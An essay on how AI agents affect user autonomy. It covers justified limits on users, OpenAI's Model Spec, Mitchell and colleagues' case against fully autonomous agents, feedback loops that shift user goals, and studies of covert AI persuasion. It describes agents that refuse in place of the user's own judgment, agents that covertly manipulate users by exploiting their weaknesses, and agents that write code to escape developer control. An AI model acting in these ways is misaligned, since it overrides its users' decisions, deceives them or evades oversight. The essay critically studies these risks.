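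Restrictions on malicious users are the easiest to accept, because the people those users would harm have not consented to the harm. But an agent cannot observe intentions directly, so a rule meant for malicious users also affects honest ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests to an agent come from people trying to break into someone else's accounts. A safeguard that refuses nine of these requests and, by mistake, 1% of the honest ones would block about 100 honest requests to stop nine malicious ones. That may be worthwhile if the agent could help someone empty a bank account, but it is hardly worthwhile if the worst outcome is a nuisance email.

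Bad judgment is a more difficult reason for limiting users, since people who make a mistake are still acting on their own decisions. The 1998 report does not specify how bad the judgment must be or who should assess it. Everyone judges badly at times, so a broad reading would permit almost any restriction. A restriction is easier to defend if it leaves the decision with the user. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a folder of family photographs delays a user who really wants to delete them by a few seconds, while an agent that refuses replaces the user's judgment with the designer's.

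Constraints that serve a higher-level goal are easiest to justify when users choose them. For example, someone saving for a flat might tell a shopping agent to spend no more than $50 a week, even if they later ask it to spend more. If they do ask, the agent has to work out whether they are giving in to temptation or no longer want the flat. A one-day delay would handle both cases fairly well, because most temptations pass and a change of plan can usually wait.

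Standardisation can restrict users in ways that matter to them, but it also spares them from relearning an interface whenever they change systems. Users would benefit from a standard way to stop agents. Someone who uses one agent for email and another for shopping should not have to remember two emergency commands, and hardly anyone has a strong preference about what the command is.

### Starting a steam plant

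One case from the 1996 workshop shows how much the justification for a limit depends on circumstances. Mark Rosenstein of Bellcore, a telephone research company, described a training system that taught US Navy students to start a ship's steam propulsion plant. Some steps had to come before others, but several sequences would work. Students who tried the various possibilities came to understand the plant quite well. But the Navy was unhappy with the prototype because it wanted students to learn one fixed procedure.

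A simplified example shows what each side stood to gain. Suppose there are five steps: check the water, light the burner, start the oil pump, test the oil pressure and open the steam valve. The water check must come before the burner, the pump must come before the pressure test, and the valve must come last. Six sequences satisfy these rules. If the pump fails to start, a student who has learned only one sequence, in which the pump comes second, won't know what to do next, but one who knows the rules can light the burner while someone repairs the pump.

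The Navy still had good reasons for its procedure. Many people rotated through these jobs, and a shared sequence helped them understand what their colleagues were doing. Extra options could confuse novices, and people under stress are more likely to complete a fixed procedure successfully. But when equipment breaks, technicians need to know the alternatives. Friedman's report concludes that "autonomy is situated", meaning that it depends on the context.

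This is true but gives designers little guidance. A more useful answer is to separate training from operation. Students could explore every sequence on a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and then follow the standard procedure on board unless something broke. The same arrangement would suit a company that uses AI agents to manage its servers. Staff could experiment on a copy of the system, while the agent followed an agreed procedure on the real one and people kept the authority to depart from that procedure.

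### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies now set limits of this kind for very many users. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The description now lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI's Model Spec combines serving users with a fixed order of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), Constantin writes that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need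 protection.

OpenAI is more reluctant than the 1998 report to restrict users for bad judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. The model may point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This is a sensible way to serve higher-level goals, because the user still decides what those goals are.

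The developer's place in this order is harder to justify by Friedman's reasons. A shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model might restrict it to the shop's own products. The restriction does not protect anyone or serve customers' deeper goals, but it does little harm if customers know about it and can shop elsewhere. If they believe the assistant is searching the whole market, the restriction misleads them, as inaccurate text on a product's packaging would.

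OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A published rule lets users see which limits the company intends, but they can't be sure that the model they are using will observe those limits or respect their decisions.

### Delegating everything

Mitchell and colleagues propose a much broader limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels of agent. At the first, a program only displays a model's output. At the second, the model chooses which part of the program runs; at the third, which tools to use; and at the fourth, whether to continue with another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues examined how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

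Mitchell and colleagues reason that errors and risks build up as people give up control. A model that only displays text can display something false. If the same model chooses tools, it can choose the wrong one, and over many steps one mistake can lead to others. Up to the fourth level, developers still determine what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way to contact them that the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

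Someone who values user autonomy could reply that a person may freely choose to delegate everything. A busy person who hands all their correspondence to an agent is acting on their own decision, and a ban would prevent them from doing so. Mitchell and colleagues answer other opponents, such as those who hope that fully autonomous systems will help solve climate change, but do not address this reply. The reply has some force because Mitchell and colleagues list assistance as a benefit that grows with an agent's autonomy. In their example, an agent helps a blind person on busy staircases, and that person could gain a great deal of independence from an agent that needs few instructions.

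However, the reply holds only if the user can take the task back. Autonomy in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense is a capability, and a user who hands over everything to an agent that can override them gives up that capability for the future. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom does not entitle people to sell themselves into slavery. A person who delegates everything but can cancel the arrangement tomorrow keeps their autonomy, even if they seldom use it.

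The user's choice also cannot justify risks to other people. People in the path of a mistakenly launched missile would not have consented to the launch, even if the officers had freely delegated their work. The argument against full autonomy is therefore strongest for weapons and weakest for personal tasks that the user can reverse.

How much the proposal would forbid depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define it in the text as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints, but their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code, which coding agents already do every day. A coding agent in a sandbox it can't leave would therefore be fully autonomous by the table's definition but not by the text's. The text's definition is better, because the main danger is that an agent escapes human control, and much of the code agents write poses no such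 danger.

### Agents that shape their users' goals

An agent can change what its user wants, but the argument so far has considered only whether it serves or obstructs goals the user already has. Burr and colleagues studied this in software that learns from people's reactions. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises their concern that positive feedback between a user and a learning agent can steer the user away from what benefits them, and may exploit and reinforce their weaknesses, as in compulsive behaviour.

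For an example of such a loop, suppose a news agent shows its user 100 stories a week, half about politics and half about gardening. The user opens 60% of the political stories and 50% of the gardening ones. Each week the agent sets the next week's mix in proportion to the number of stories the user opened on each topic. Politics rises to 55% of the stories after one week and 86% after ten, although the user's tastes have not changed. If reading so much politics then makes the user more interested in it, the agent will have changed their tastes too, and anyone who checks its records will find that it is giving them what they want.

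Burr and colleagues suggest that negative feedback might help. In this example, the agent could make further political stories less likely as their share grew. The user would still see gardening stories, but the designer would have to decide how much politics is too much. Asking the user to set the mix would be better for autonomy, though it would add one more setting.

Friedman allows for goals that users discover through a technology or owe partly to the people around them, which answers part of the objection. But this does not distinguish a friend who introduces someone to gardening from a company that profits by making them anxious about politics. Both influence the person's goals, and the person may sincerely hold the new ones in either case.

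Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) later drew this distinction in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. The friend's influence is not covert, so it is not manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) draws the line slightly differently, between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses this process by deceiving them.

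These accounts can lead to different judgments of the same agent. A shopping agent might learn when its user is tired and save its offers for those hours. If everything it says about the products is true, it is not obviously deceptive. But it exploits a weakness that the user doesn't know it has detected, so it is manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition. Their definition is more useful for judging agents, because an agent with years of personal data can exploit people without telling them anything false.

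If an influence depends on staying hidden, disclosure should weaken it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in earlier work. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion on all 60, by an estimated two points or more, while a simple label made little difference. This supports telling users what an agent is trying to achieve. It does not prove that the persuasion was manipulative, since people may also discount good arguments from someone with an obvious agenda.

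Covert influence on political views seems to be fairly weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

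This is reassuring for autonomy, because the stronger effect came from the method that users could recognise and resist. Velez and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. The effects of open persuasion also mostly fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points at a follow-up in September 2026.

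Still, agents may have considerable influence over what people want. A shopping agent has more chances to persuade than the covert chatbot, which could argue only when economic policy came up. People are also less likely to have firm opinions about a product such as a toaster than about politics. The agent can also choose which products the user sees, which may influence the user more than any argument it makes for them.

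### People who do not use the agent

An agent can fully support its user's autonomy and still harm other people. A landlord, for example, could set a mail filter to delete all messages from tenants about repairs. The landlord understands the rule, can change it at any time, and gets the desired result, but the tenants have no heating and don't know why nobody answers. They are indirect stakeholders, people affected by a system they don't use.

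The 1998 report's limits would not clearly help them. Its safety limit covers malicious users, but the landlord may simply dislike complaints. Agents with access to personal data raise the same difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that can access its user's phone conversations and social media, and could publish intimate information about other people. The user's permission is not enough, because those people never agreed to the agent's access.

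Friedman and Nissenbaum could fairly answer that they proposed autonomy as one criterion among several. Their earlier work on bias already covered systems that unfairly discriminate against people. Value sensitive design goes further by requiring designers to identify indirect stakeholders from the start. In one of its best-known cases, researchers installed large screens in windowless offices that showed live video of a public plaza. The office workers got a pleasant view, but the researchers also asked people in the plaza how they felt about appearing in the video.

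In the 2013 talk "Agents of Value", Friedman proposed agents that understand their users' values. Such an agent would improve on a filter that only follows rules, since most landlords presumably don't want their tenants to freeze and would welcome a warning. But it would protect other people only as far as its user cares about them, so an agent that perfectly understood an indifferent landlord would still delete the messages.

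OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar weakness. Its value of care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, and the October revision expanded the guidance on side effects. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override. The firm limits still prevent users from authorising serious harm this way. However, side effects often fall on people outside the conversation, and it is odd to let a user waive those people's protection.

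### Different meanings of autonomy

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers use "autonomy" for different things. In their 2023 review, Bennett and colleagues found that the word could refer to a feeling of control, material influence, or a person's identity, and that it was unclear how compatible these meanings were. Someone using a software agent to select news may feel in control and be able to change every setting while the agent gradually alters what they care about. Researchers who measured only the feeling of control would miss this change.

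Bennett and colleagues also distinguished work on autonomy by timescale, from interactions lasting seconds to effects over much of a person's life. The approval prompts and stop buttons of current agents mostly concern short interactions. Burr's feedback loops take weeks or years, so an afternoon-long experiment would miss them.

Researchers also disagreed about whether autonomy means independence from other people or depends on relationships with them. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition starts from the individual, emphasizing "one's own" decisions and goals. Someone who starts from relationships would consider the landlord's tenants sooner and be less inclined to treat help from others as a loss of autonomy. They might also see a gain when an agent helps a family make decisions together, even if each member then makes fewer decisions alone.
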